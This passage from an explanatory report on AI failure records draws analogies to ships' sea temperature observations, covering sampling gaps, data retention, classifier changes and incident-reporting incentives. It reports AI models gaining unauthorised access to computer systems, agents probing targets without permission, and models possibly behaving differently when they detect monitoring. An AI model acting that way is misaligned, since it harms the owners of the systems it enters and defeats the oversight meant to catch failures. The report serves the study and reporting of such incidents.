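Multiplying each failure rate by its group's true share of tasks, 90 or 10 per cent, and adding the results gives 0.59 per cent again. When reviewers choose how many flagged and unflagged tasks to check, they know the weights because they set them. Here customers' choices and contracts determine what enters the records, so the company has to find the shares elsewhere, perhaps in billing data that give the length of each task but not its content.

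OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple form of reweighting. It draws messages from a table that kept a different fraction of ChatGPT traffic at different times, and weights them to keep the sample in proportion to the total number of messages sent. This corrects for busy and quiet periods, but it can't make up for groups of users who are missing from the table.

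Reweighting also requires the recorded hard tasks to be typical of the unrecorded ones. If the 2,000 recorded hard tasks failed only 2 per cent of the time, and the other 8,000 failed often enough to keep the average at 5 per cent, reweighting would give 0.29 per cent, about half the true rate. This could easily happen if mostly experienced users let the company record their hard tasks. PPC Land reports that experienced Claude users succeed more often than others, even after allowing for the type of task, so hard tasks would look safer than they are.

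If no hard tasks were recorded, the company would not know what share of them failed. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from 0.09 to 10.09 per cent, no matter how many easy tasks the company had checked.

### Gaps in AI logs

Under zero data retention agreements, providers store nothing for some business customers. OpenAI offers these agreements to eligible API customers, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions only one exception, for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

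Anthropic tried to close this gap for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, by requiring customers from 9 June 2026 to let it keep their data for 30 days. It argued that checking each request and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. But Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many companies, especially in regulated industries, struggled to use models on these terms.

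Anthropic gave way on data retention within three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). But according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default, although eligible organisations can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic is also introducing a system that can store the records in the customer's own cloud account. Automated monitoring checks them there for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen passwords, and sends any alerts to the customer. OpenAI is testing a similar system that would show it only the category and severity of an alert.

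This gap matters because it includes banks, hospitals and law firms, where a wrong answer can be expensive or dangerous. Anthropic discussed the problem with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system, so the concern extends beyond a few firms.

The new systems are designed to detect misuse, not errors such as wrong doses. This is an inference, but the same design could also support routine failure reports. A hospital could run an agreed failure classifier on the records in its own cloud account and send out only the number of tasks and failures, so the letters would never leave its control.

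Consumer records also have gaps. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, but left out business and education plans, logged-out users, people who had opted out of training, and those who gave their age as under 18. They also excluded deleted conversations and banned accounts. There are good privacy reasons for most of these exclusions, but children and banned users are especially important to a study of failures, and people may be more likely to delete a conversation that went badly. OpenAI has kept several of the exclusions in a later data series that runs to December 2025.

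One provider's users can't represent another's. Programming made up 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages, compared with 33 per cent of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic study. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because only the Claude figure is limited to work, but Chatterji and colleagues think the two services also have different kinds of users. Anthropic's usage studies also cover only part of Claude's traffic. According to PPC Land, they sample Claude's apps and Anthropic's own API, which are separate from Claude use through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

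Nobody can collect the logs of open-weight models running on private machines. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one copy may answer ten questions and another ten million. Outsiders therefore know neither how many failures occur nor how much the models are used.

Records from customers also miss what happens inside the developer. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents happened during the company's own cybersecurity tests, so even a perfect sample of customers' conversations would not have included them. Staff may also use a new model for months before any customer does.

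Finally, some kinds of work hardly appear because few people use AI for them. In data from January 2025, Anthropic found that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in only 36 per cent of jobs, though that share has probably risen since. Coursework also tends to make up a larger share of use in poorer countries, and a large record of homework questions would be a weak basis for judging how the same model would perform in a clinic there.

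Each gap probably needs its own remedy. The suggestions below are inferences, and the second would reach only people who want to help.

| Missing use | What might fill the gap |
|---|---|
| Customers with zero retention | Failure counts from the customer's own cloud account |
| Open-weight models on private machines | Volunteers who install a standard recording tool |
| Opted-out users and deleted chats | Live counts that store no text, if users accept them |
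| Use inside the developer | The developer's internal logs |
| Sectors with little adoption | Recruiting early users, as port officers recruit ships |

### Requests that go to a weaker model

Anthropic uses safeguards to keep its strongest generally available models away from some dangerous subjects, much as a captain keeps a ship away from a storm. Classifiers check every request to the Fable models. If a request concerns offensive cybersecurity or certain areas of biology, a weaker Opus model is meant to answer instead, and the user can see the switch. Anthropic says this happens with a large fraction of questions on subjects such as virology, toxicology and drug design, and it does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research. When Anthropic adjusted the biology safeguards to help healthcare professionals with more clinical tasks, requests about virology, toxicology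 and molecular design still went to Opus.

Fable's record will therefore contain few of these requests, and the weaker model's record will contain extra ones, which can distort a comparison between them. Suppose two equally good models each answer a million ordinary requests and fail in 0.1 per cent of them. One model also receives 20,000 risky requests diverted from the other, and fails in 5 per cent of those. Its overall failure rate is then almost 0.2 per cent, about twice the other's, even though the models are equally good.

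Whether the diversion causes an error depends on the question. An insurer who wants to know how often Fable fails its current customers can use Fable's record as it is, because those customers don't get Fable's answers to the diverted requests. The same record would be a poor guide to what would happen if Anthropic gave biologists full access or if someone found a way past the classifiers. Similarly, a shipowner needs to know what waves ships meet, but a climate researcher needs to know what waves occur whether or not ships meet them.

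AI providers can count the diverted requests to measure how much is missing from the stronger model's record, just as satellite tracking of ships shows the size of the empty area around a storm. But this count leaves out requests that users never make, such as the questions a virologist has learned not to ask.

### How a provider could repeat the 2007 test

A provider with good logs could run the same test on itself, though no company is known to have done so. Consumer chats, which Anthropic already retains, would be the best place to start. The provider would label every failure in a large random sample to get a reference rate. It would then remove everything a narrower record would lack and recalculate the rate. For example, it could remove chats with attached files, which OpenAI's study of misbehaviour left out. Finally, it would draw perhaps 20 random samples the same size as the narrower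 record to see how much the rate varies by chance.

With the easy and hard tasks above, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 59 failures, and 19 out of 20 such samples would contain roughly 44 to 74. A record that captured only a fifth of the hard tasks would contain about 21 failures. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference, so the provider would know that this record was biased and by how much.

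The provider should repeat the test for each type of task and failure, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. It should also check for clusters. If one customer's agent runs the same faulty routine a thousand times, the log contains a thousand tasks but little more than one independent observation.

As with the reanalyses, the reference has gaps. A provider can't remove zero-retention customers' data from its logs to see what difference it makes, because the data was never there. It could roughly estimate the difference from companies that used Fable with 30-day retention in the summer of 2026 and later switched to zero retention, if their contracts allowed it and it calculated their failure rates before deleting the data. It would still learn nothing about the companies that refused to use Fable until the terms changed.

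Such a test could also help a provider decide where to collect more data. *Sparse observations induce large biases* (2023) applied the method to the ocean's uptake of carbon dioxide. Estimates based on current sampling exaggerated the trend in uptake by 20 to 35 per cent globally and by 50 to 130 per cent in the Southern Ocean. With 1,000 evenly distributed sites, the error fell below 15 per cent. A provider that already has millions of consumer chats would probably learn more from a few thousand records from hospitals than from another million chats.

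### Users can react to logging

Unlike storms, people may change their behavior when they are observed. If a company keeps a record of what they type, they can choose another service, leave out awkward details or save their riskiest questions for a private model. Companies can also decline to report.

The dispute over 30-day retention is the best evidence of such a reaction. The rule was meant to give Anthropic a fuller view of how people used its strongest models, but it made those models hard for many regulated companies to use. Anthropic could have logged every task from the customers who accepted the rule and still had an unrepresentative record.

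This evidence is about how companies choose a product, not how individuals choose their words. Nobody seems to have published a good comparison of what the same people ask a chatbot with and without logging. Counting the users who opt out or delete chats would not be enough to show whether logging changes what people ask, because people do both for many reasons. A provider could learn more by offering zero retention to a random selection of willing customers and comparing their requests with those of the other willing customers. It would have to tally the length and subject of requests as they arrived, because it could not store the text of requests from the zero-retention group.

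Ships' reports improve forecasts, and captains use forecasts to avoid storms, so a better observing system may receive fewer reports from storms. Publishing AI failure rates could similarly change how people use the models. If hospitals learned that a model often gets doses wrong, many would stop using it for doses or check its letters more carefully. Patients would be safer, but the next year's failure rate would be measured on a different set of tasks.

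Models might also behave differently when observed, since some can recognise a test. Ordinary logging happens outside the conversation, so a model normally has little evidence of it. But if a deployer's system instructions mentioned that reviewers would read the output, the model might behave more carefully than it does elsewhere. Each task's record should therefore include whether the instructions mentioned monitoring.

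## Can a trend be trusted when ships and instruments change?

Even a record with no gaps can show a false trend if the ships or instruments change over time. This has happened at least three times in sea temperature records, and climate researchers found each error by a different method. AI records can have the same kind of error because providers keep replacing their models, classifiers and products.

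### The drop of 1945

In 1945 the world's average surface temperature appeared to fall abruptly by about 0.3 °C. Thompson, Kennedy and colleagues (2008), in *A large discontinuity in the mid-twentieth century*, made the drop easier to see by filtering out natural swings in the climate. Most of the other sudden drops coincided with major volcanic eruptions, according to a report on the news site Scoop, but this one didn't, and it appeared only over the sea.

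Thompson and colleagues blamed the instruments. US ships tended to take engine-room readings, which run warm, while British ships tended to use uninsulated buckets, which lose heat by evaporation on the way up. According to the paper's figures, as quoted by the blog Climate Audit (2008), US ships supplied about 80 per cent of the readings from January 1942 to August 1945, and British ships about 5 per cent. The US share then fell to about 30 per cent.

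A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Engine-room readings from the period were on average 0.52 °C warmer than bucket readings. If every US reading came from an engine room and every other reading from a bucket, the change in the US share would lower the average sea temperature by

(0.8 − 0.3) × 0.52 °C = 0.26 °C

with no change in the sea itself. The real mix was messier, and the global average includes land, so this doesn't account for the whole drop, but it is large enough to explain much of it. Thompson and colleagues expected a correction to change the history of the mid-century climate but not the warming over the whole century.

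The figure of 0.52 °C comes from Chan and Huybers (2021), in *Correcting Observational Biases in Sea Surface Temperature Observations Removes Anomalous Warmth*, who separated the readings by method. They measured how much warmer the sea appeared in 1941–45 than in the five years before and the five years after:

| Readings used | Apparent wartime warmth |
|---|---|
| All, uncorrected | 0.41 °C |
| Buckets only | 0.18 °C |
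| Engine rooms only | 0.08 °C |
| All, adjusted for differences between groups of ships | 0.13 °C |
| Daytime only, with the same adjustment | 0.09 °C |

Neither bucket readings nor engine-room readings show much wartime warmth on their own. The pooled record does, because readings identified as coming from buckets made up 6 per cent of the total during the war, compared with 44 per cent before and after it, while the engine-room share rose from 25 to 50 per cent.

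Even the bucket readings from wartime were not quite comparable with those from peacetime. They were warmer at night than by day, probably because crews took the bucket indoors to read the thermometer without showing a light. Leaving out the night readings brought the wartime warmth within the range of natural variation in climate models. But Chan and Huybers had to work with poor records. Only 17 per cent of wartime readings had an explicitly recorded method, and researchers had to infer it for the rest, for example from how much the recorded temperature varied between day and night.

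Coral records provide a check that doesn't depend on ships, and *Indian Ocean corals reveal crucial role of World War II bias* found no shift from warm to cool in them around the end of the war. Correcting the ships' records has nevertheless been slow. In February 2026, Sandford and Rayner were still removing leftover wartime warmth from the UK Met Office's sea temperature dataset (*Addressing the World War 2 Warm Anomaly in HadSST.4.2.0.0*). They traced most of it to the corrections for engine-room readings.

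### Six million pairs of readings

Sorting readings by method can't reveal every difference, since two fleets may use buckets in different ways. For *Correcting datasets leads to more homogeneous early-twentieth-century sea surface warming* (2019), Chan, Kent and colleagues sorted bucket readings from 1908 to 1941 into 46 groups by country and "deck", the set of punch cards that had once held the data. To look for differences between fleets, they paired readings from different groups taken within 300 km and two days of each other, which gave 6.1 million pairs.

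After an adjustment for the expected effects of location, season and time of day, each pair has a simple form:

reading A − reading B = offset of group A − offset of group B + random error

The true temperature cancels out because both ships were in much the same water. Pairs can also be used to compare groups whose ships never met. If German readings are 0.3 °C above British ones, and British readings are 0.1 °C above Dutch ones, then German readings are about 0.4 °C above Dutch ones. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate all the offsets at once, letting each vary by region and by five-year period.

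The average offsets for the 46 groups ranged from 0.3 °C too cold to 0.6 °C too warm. Twenty-one were statistically significant, but only six remained so after a strict correction for testing so many groups.

One of the most important errors arose when records from the main Japanese collection were digitised. Crews had taken the collection's pre-1932 readings in whole degrees Fahrenheit, and someone later converted them to Celsius and rounded them to a tenth of a degree, which added some noise but almost no bias. Harvard's engineering school explains that more of the readings came from naval ships as war approached. When the US Air Force digitised that part of the collection, it cut off the tenths, so that 15.9 °C became 15 °C.

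If the tenths digits are spread evenly from 0 to 9, dropping them lowers the average temperature by 0.45 °C. Chan and colleagues used the actual digits in the earlier Japanese records and predicted a drop of 0.46 °C. Their pairs showed a smaller drop of 0.35 ± 0.07 °C, perhaps because the two sets of records also differed in other ways. The manual for the digitised records confirmed that the digits had been dropped.

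Researchers often check sea temperatures against the air temperatures that ships record at night, but this would not have revealed the error, because the digitisers had truncated the air temperatures too.

Correcting the offsets raised the estimated warming between 1908 and 1941 from 0.31 to 0.55 °C in the North Pacific and lowered it from 0.85 to 0.65 °C in the North Atlantic. Climate researchers had been trying to explain the large contrast between the two oceans, much of which came from the offsets.

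Chan and colleagues tested the corrections against weather stations on land, which they had not used to calculate the offsets. Off East Asia, the sea had appeared to cool by 0.06 °C. After correction it warmed by 0.34 °C, almost exactly the 0.33 °C recorded on the neighbouring land. Off the eastern United States, the correction reduced the warming from 0.91 °C to 0.64 °C, which was still twice the 0.32 °C on land. The corrections therefore seem to have removed a real error but left others.

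### Why more reports don't remove a group offset

The estimated global trend for 1908 to 1941 hardly changed, from 0.51 to 0.56 °C. Its margin of error changed more, rising from 0.03 °C in an earlier Met Office dataset to 0.10 °C once the researchers allowed for group offsets.

Averaging more readings from one group reduces their random errors but not the offset they all share. For several groups of equal size with unrelated offsets, the error of the overall average is

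error = √(typical offset² / number of groups + random error² / number of readings)

Suppose there are ten groups with a typical offset of 0.2 °C, and single readings have a random error of 1.5 °C. The error in the average is 0.065 °C with 10,000 readings and still 0.063 °C with a million. Someone who ignored the offsets would calculate errors of 0.015 and 0.0015 °C, and would become much too confident as the archive grew.

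A group of readings with a constant offset biases a trend only if the group's share of all readings changes. Deck 156, a group of unknown nationality, read 0.22 °C too cold in the North Atlantic. It supplied 41 per cent of the readings there from 1908 to 1912 but only 7 per cent after the First World War. That drop of 34 percentage points raises the average by about 0.07 °C, which looks like warming. Chan and colleagues estimate that the group contributed 0.05 ± 0.03 °C to the trend.

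### An error that every fleet shared

Pairing cannot detect a bias shared by every group, because it measures only the differences between groups, and the statistical model forces the offsets to average zero over all pairs and years. If every fleet changed to a bucket that read colder, the paired readings would still agree.

Sippel, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations*, found what seems to be an error of this kind by comparing the ocean with the land. They could not simply subtract one average from the other, because land and sea warm at different rates and the early records cover only parts of each. Instead they:

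1. took climate simulations, in which the global average temperature is known exactly;
2. trained a statistical model to estimate that average from only those parts of the land, or of the ocean, for which real measurements exist;
3. fed the real land and ocean measurements into the trained models;
4. compared the two estimates of the global average.

The estimates agreed well except between about 1900 and 1930, when the ocean estimate was on average 0.26 °C colder. None of the 602 simulations produced a gap like this through natural variation. The gap also appeared in 99 coastal areas with both land and sea measurements. Corals and other natural records suggested cooling in the western Atlantic at that time but not across the world's oceans.

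Sippel and colleagues think the likely cause is that both fleets and buckets changed. Ships gradually moved from wooden buckets to canvas ones, which are easier to handle but lose more heat. US instructions told observers to leave the thermometer in the sample on deck for at least three minutes, which gave the water time to cool. The standard corrections assumed that such differences changed slowly and smoothly around the world, but the mix of fleets was changing fast.

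Later work supports part of this explanation. Chan, Gebbie and Huybers (2025) used the size of the daily temperature cycle in ships' readings to date the change of buckets. They concluded that it was mostly complete by the early 1900s, about two decades earlier than researchers had commonly assumed. If so, the standard corrections would have been too small for much of the period.

Another record is harder to reconcile with a cold bias in the sea readings. *An observational record of global gridded near-surface air temperature from 1781* (Morice, 2025) combines air temperatures from land stations and ships, which don't depend on the buckets used to sample seawater. If the sea readings were too cold, this record ought to be warmer than the datasets that use them, but from 1888 to 1913 it is 0.1 to 0.2 °C cooler. Ships' air temperatures have errors of their own, and Morice calls for further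 work.

The cold bias is probably real, because land stations and corals both indicate it and are unlikely to share the same faults. Its size is less certain. A 2026 guide by Chan, Kent and colleagues, *Choosing the Right Sea Surface Temperature Dataset*, lists only two dataset families that specifically correct the bias. Both do so by tying sea temperatures to land temperatures, so their agreement with the land is not new evidence. The guide also warns against trusting agreement between datasets in general. All of the sea temperature datasets in the last major UN climate assessment contained the cold period, and many datasets share archives and methods.

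### The same arithmetic with AI

Suppose two AI providers contribute to a shared record of failures. Their models behave identically, but the first provider's classifier flags 0.4 per cent of tasks and the second's flags 0.1 per cent. The first provider's share of the tasks in the record then falls from 80 to 30 per cent, as the US share of ship readings did in 1945.

before: 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.34%

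after: 0.3 × 0.4% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 0.19%

The pooled rate falls by 44 per cent although neither model has improved. The same shift could hide a decline in safety. If both models became 50 per cent more likely to fail, and their flag rates rose proportionally, to 0.6 and 0.15 per cent, the later pooled rate would be 0.285 per cent, still below the original 0.34.

Publishing each provider's rate separately would prevent both mistakes. Anyone who needs a single total could hold the providers' shares fixed at 80 and 20 per cent. The total would then stay at 0.34 per cent in the first case and rise to 0.51 per cent in the second.

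Fixed shares still don't show that the two models are equally good. That would require running both classifiers on the same tasks. If 10,000 shared tasks were typical of both providers' work, the first classifier would flag about 40 and the second about 10. Such a gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and it couldn't be due to the models because both classifiers had read the same output.

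### What changes in AI records

People most want a failure record to show the effect of a new model version, but other changes can produce a similar effect or mask it.

| What changes | Example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-5.4 follows GPT-5.2 | An old classifier misses the new model's failures, so the model looks safer |
| Classifier | A company adopts a stricter grader | Every model looks worse from that day |
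| Product | Customers move from short chats to long agent tasks | Failures per task rise, although the model is no worse at either kind |
| Reporting law | New York's reporting duty starts on 1 January 2027 | The number of official reports jumps |
| Press attention | Newspapers take up deepfakes | More cases reach public databases |

The list of failures a company tracks can also grow. If the company adds a new category, such as calculator hacking, to its classifier, the total recorded failure rate will rise that day, even if the behaviour is months old.

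Anthropic introduced and then relaxed its 30-day retention rule in the summer of 2026, so any failure rate calculated from the retained records would have covered a different mix of customers before and after each decision.

California's fleet of self-driving cars changed when Cruise withdrew in 2023. If Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than the others, its departure would have lowered the state's overall crash rate without any improvement in the remaining cars. The gain in street safety would have been real, unlike the apparent cooling of the sea in 1945, but it would not have been evidence of technical progress.

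### Keeping old and new measurements comparable

The methods below come from the ships, and their use for AI failure records is an inference.

The first safeguard is to keep the raw records. Researchers can add about half a degree to the truncated Japanese readings to correct the average, but they can't recover the lost digit of any single reading from the digitised file. An AI company loses similar detail when it stores only "failure" or "no failure". Many classifiers produce a score, such as 0.62, and flag anything above a chosen threshold. If the company keeps the scores, an analyst can later apply a new threshold to old tasks. If it also keeps the text, the analyst can apply a new classifier. Privacy rules will often forbid keeping all the text, but a company could keep a modest random sample from users who agree to it.

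Running the old and new detectors on the same tasks also helps. Suppose a company's classifier flags 0.30 per cent of tasks in June, and a new one flags 0.20 per cent in July. The company also runs the new classifier on 100,000 of the June tasks, and it flags 210 where the old one flagged 300. Measured with the new classifier, the rate went from 0.21 to 0.20 per cent, so nearly all of the apparent fall came from the change of classifier.

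The overlap has a margin of error. If all 210 tasks were also among the old classifier's 300, the ratio between the two would be 0.70, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.65 to 0.75, or roughly 7 per cent either way. After ten changes of classifier, each with a similar overlap, the accumulated error would be about 23 per cent. Running the newest classifier on stored samples from every earlier period would be better, because it avoids multiplying the ratios together.

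The overlap should include every common kind of task. The error in a ship's bucket readings varies with the weather, and the difference between two classifiers may likewise vary between tasks such as medical letters and computer code. One overall ratio would then become inaccurate when the mix of tasks changed.

Companies should record the date and nature of every change. In the 2019 study, one German group of readings was 0.33 °C too warm between the wars, and a growing share of its readings were in whole degrees. That may be a clue to the cause, but nobody can be sure because the surviving documents contain no record of a major change to the data. Companies should also avoid replacing the model and the classifier on the same day. If they do and the failure rate changes, the overlap is the only way to tell which replacement was responsible.

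### Nearby ships share the same sea

Pairing worked for ships because two ships close together were measuring nearly the same water. Two AI tasks that run in the same minute may have nothing in common. One may be a hospital letter and the other a tax question, and even two hospital letters concern different patients. For AI, somebody has to arrange the shared conditions that nearby ships already had.

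Comparing two classifiers is fairly easy, since both can read the same finished transcripts. Comparing two models takes more work, because both must receive the same requests and one classifier should grade both sets of answers. Providers can't freely exchange their customers' conversations, so they would need donated or artificial ones.

Replaying a request also differs from using the product, which is why OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was so far off. Agent tasks are even harder to replay, because a fair repeat needs the same files, tools and permissions as the original, and a copy of the customer's systems where the agent can do no damage.

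Analysts could instead match live tasks by subject, length, language and the tools available, but this comparison is weaker than the one between ships. Two ships 200 km apart may be in water of slightly different temperatures, but once analysts remove the usual differences between places, either ship is about as likely to be in the warmer water. Most of the remaining difference therefore averages out over thousands of pairs. The customers of two AI providers may differ consistently in one direction. If one provider attracts more experienced users, matching more pairs will not remove that advantage.

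Comparing matched tasks, like comparing paired ships, can miss a shared error, because classifiers built from the same model could all miss the same failures. Finding such an error would take outside evidence, such as pharmacists' corrections, much as Sippel and colleagues used land temperature records to check those from the sea.

Even then, the comparison with the land relied on the physics that links land warming to ocean warming. No such law links dosing errors in one hospital to errors in tax advice, or even to errors in another hospital. If pharmacists correct more letters this year while the classifier's overall rate stays flat, both records could be right. The corrections fairly test the classifier only on the letters those pharmacists checked.

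## Why do ships take part, and would AI companies?

Shared test sets, overlapping classifiers and matched tasks are useful only if companies agree to take part. Weather services recruit ships mainly by making it easy to take part and by thanking the people who do the work.

### What ships get in return

Taking part costs a shipping company very little. Weather services lend instruments to some ships, train the crews and pay for sending the reports. WMO lets the country that receives the reports limit its costs by accepting them only from a certain area of ocean.

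Ships also get forecasts and storm warnings, but these aren't quite a reward for reporting, because governments issue the same warnings to all ships, whether they report four times a day or never. A purely selfish shipowner would leave the reporting to others, but few object, probably mainly because reporting takes so little effort.

The ship's officers do the extra work, so many countries reward them directly. Some give certificates or awards to individual masters and officers, while others give them to the ship or present it with books and charts. Several weather services publish magazines for their observers, with answers to questions, praise for active ships and accounts of times when a ship's report proved useful. WMO wants services to keep completed logbooks for some years because they contain volunteers' work, and an officer may ask to see the original entries.

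### How large is the fleet?

The fleet has shrunk despite all this. Including auxiliary ships, WMO counted 7,718 ships in 1985 and 6,675 in 1994, a fall of 14 per cent. The number of fully equipped ships fell slightly faster, by 16 per cent, from 4,875 to 4,092.

About 60 per cent of the total fall came in 1994. WMO's guide doesn't explain why. Some countries may have removed inactive ships from their lists, since it seems unlikely that hundreds of crews lost interest in the same year.

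Recent counts are lower, but they measure different things. WMO's figure of 2,944 for 2024 covers ship stations that reported, while the older totals covered all ships in the scheme. WMO's *UN Ocean Conference Side Event* (2025) announces a commitment to increase participation "tenfold" to 10,000 ships by 2035, which implies a present fleet of only about 1,000. That commitment concerns commercial ships that provide both weather and surface ocean data in real time, so the smaller figure may exclude research ships and ships that report only the weather. The fleet has probably shrunk since the 1980s, but these counts can't show by how much.

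### Ten thousand ships by 2035

The plan for 10,000 ships began at the United Nations Ocean Conference in Nice in June 2025. A month later GOOS, the international programme that coordinates ocean observations, reported in *10 000 Ships for the Ocean* (2025) that companies including MSC, Maersk and Brittany Ferries had pledged nearly 500 ships. Reaching 10,000 would take about 950 more ships every year.

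The plan relies on automated sensors and probably couldn't work without them. WMO listed 74 port officers and offices in 2025, each with about 40 ships on average now. If the same 74 had to look after 10,000 ships, each would have about 135. Laurent Mortier, an oceanography professor who spoke at the launch, said that success would depend on standardising and automating the work so that fleet managers could handle it.

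The appeal to shipowners has changed too. WMO now calls joining a "smart business move" that makes ships more efficient and reduces costs and risks. A company that installs a sensor on 200 ships will want a financial return, rather than the awards and magazines that suit officers who give up part of their watch.

An AI scheme could automate most of its recording from the start, so the effort of reporting would be less of an obstacle for AI companies than it has been for ships. The consequences of reporting might still discourage them from taking part.

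### Reporting on the sky and reporting on yourself

Nobody blames a shipping company for the weather its officers report. The most sensitive thing in a report is usually the ship's own position, which could help pirates find it. A weather service can protect the ship by hiding its call sign from the public, but analysts use the call sign to look up the height of the ship's instruments, and monitoring centres need it to tell which ship's barometer reads too high. A permanent code in place of the call sign would still allow both uses, provided the weather service kept a record of which code belonged to which ship. However, anyone who knew a regular ferry's timetable could work out its code.

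An AI company that reports a wrong dose is reporting on its own product, so McGregor's warning about frank accounts and lawsuits applies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that such a report may show when the company found out about the error and what its engineers knew, which would interest regulators and prosecutors too.

A hypothetical company might reason as follows. Reporting a failure will cost it $2 million in claims and lost sales. Staying silent will cost nothing unless the failure comes out, in which case the cost will be $10 million. Silence is cheaper on average if

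chance of discovery × $10 million < $2 million

which means a chance below 20 per cent. Legal protection that halved the cost of reporting would lower the threshold to 10 per cent. If the real chance of discovery is only 5 per cent, the company will still stay silent, so protection may achieve little unless somebody outside the company can also find failures.

AI companies already share some safety information. Six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) take part in a pilot run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Under a voluntary agreement from March 2025, they exchange information about exploitable flaws in models, threats from attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident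 Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies.

Much of this information is about attackers. An attacker who gets past one company's safeguards may well try another's next, so every member benefits from a warning. A company has much less to gain by telling its rivals how often its model gets a dose wrong. So although the agreement is good evidence that competitors can cooperate, it is weak evidence that they would exchange failure rates.

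Deployers are in a slightly different position, because a hospital, for example, would be reporting on a model that another company built. But the hospital sent the letter, and the patient may sue the hospital as well as the model's provider.

### Which costs could a scheme reduce?

Customer privacy is probably the easiest problem to solve, because a hospital could keep its records and share only counts. Very small counts could still identify someone, so the scheme would need a minimum group size, as Clio has.

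Trade secrets need not be a serious obstacle to counting failures either. A report would have to identify the model's version, but not its training data or weights. Companies may also want to hide how much customers use their products, and random sampling lets them report a failure rate without revealing this. If reviewers find 110 failures in a sample of 100,000 tasks, the estimated failure rate is 0.11 per cent, whether the company handled a million tasks that month or a billion. A central office would need each company's total number of tasks only to combine several companies' rates, and it could keep those totals confidential.

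Companies have to disclose more for investigators to find the cause of a failure. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, warn that developers have been reluctant to share technical details that may be critical for learning from incidents. Investigators might have to examine those details on the company's premises and publish only their conclusions.

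Reputation is a harder problem, because the company that checks most carefully for failures will find the most. If it publishes first, it will look worse than competitors that have barely checked. Companies could agree to publish on the same day, using the same definitions and a shared test of their classifiers. Removing their names would offer little protection, because a few providers dominate the market and most readers could guess which is which. A central office could begin by publishing only an industry total, but that total could fall just because a provider with a lax classifier gained customers. Anonymity might therefore be reasonable for a trial year, but not much longer.

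Liability is the hardest of these problems, since companies can't solve it by agreement. A law could bar courts and regulators from using the report itself but let them use the logs, emails and medical records behind it. A patient who took the wrong dose could still sue, but couldn't use the company's report as evidence. Companies would object that lawyers might still use the report to find other evidence, and patients might object that they had lost the clearest evidence. Reporting a routine failure rate is less dangerous to a company than describing one injury, because a rate doesn't identify a victim, although people could use it to show that the company knew its product failed.

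### How NASA gets pilots to report their own mistakes

Aviation has dealt with self-incriminating reports for decades. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, recalls briefly entering restricted airspace in California without permission. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction, and Accascina understood "remain clear" as "you are cleared". Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could have been dangerous on another day.

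Accascina reported the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has operated since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and can punish pilots, so it has the space agency NASA, which has no power over them, run the system. NASA keeps the reports confidential and removes identifying details from them. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use a report to take action against the person who sent it, and a pilot who files promptly gets limited immunity for an accidental violation. Every pilot can consult the database and read a bulletin of lessons drawn from it.

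The system has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim attribute its success to these protections and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. But the model doesn't always work well in other industries. The US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

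AI companies share some of the railways' reasons for staying out and have a few of their own. A pilot can decide alone to file a report, and the immunity covers the penalty the pilot worries about most. A company's lawyers would review its report, and protection from a regulator's fine would do little to reassure the company if thousands of customers could sue.

Pilots also know that others may have seen what they did. In a comment below Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores wrote that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without waiting for a report, whereas the public learned of recent AI break-ins only when companies chose to disclose them. This is slightly overstated, since Zaheed Kara's policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, lists independent researchers, hacked companies and government evaluators as other sources. A company may notice a break-in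 to its own systems, but a wrong dose in one of a million letters may leave no trace outside the hospital.

People report incidents more readily when they are not to blame for them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that about 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems. Pilots are seldom to blame for hitting a bird, so these reports are more like a ship's report of a gale than like Accascina's report.

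NASA's reports are event-triggered, so an AI scheme that copied the system would still need random samples to measure failure rates.

### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a technology industry group with more than 120 member organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), modelled partly on NASA's system. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face helped write the draft. Hugging Face had a direct interest because OpenAI's models had broken into its systems the month before. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on the draft and promised that no single company or part of the industry would control the findings.

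Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the main terms. The draft invites AI developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". Members would have to report an AI system that:

- accessed or exploited another organisation's system without permission;
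- breached confidential information; or
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission.

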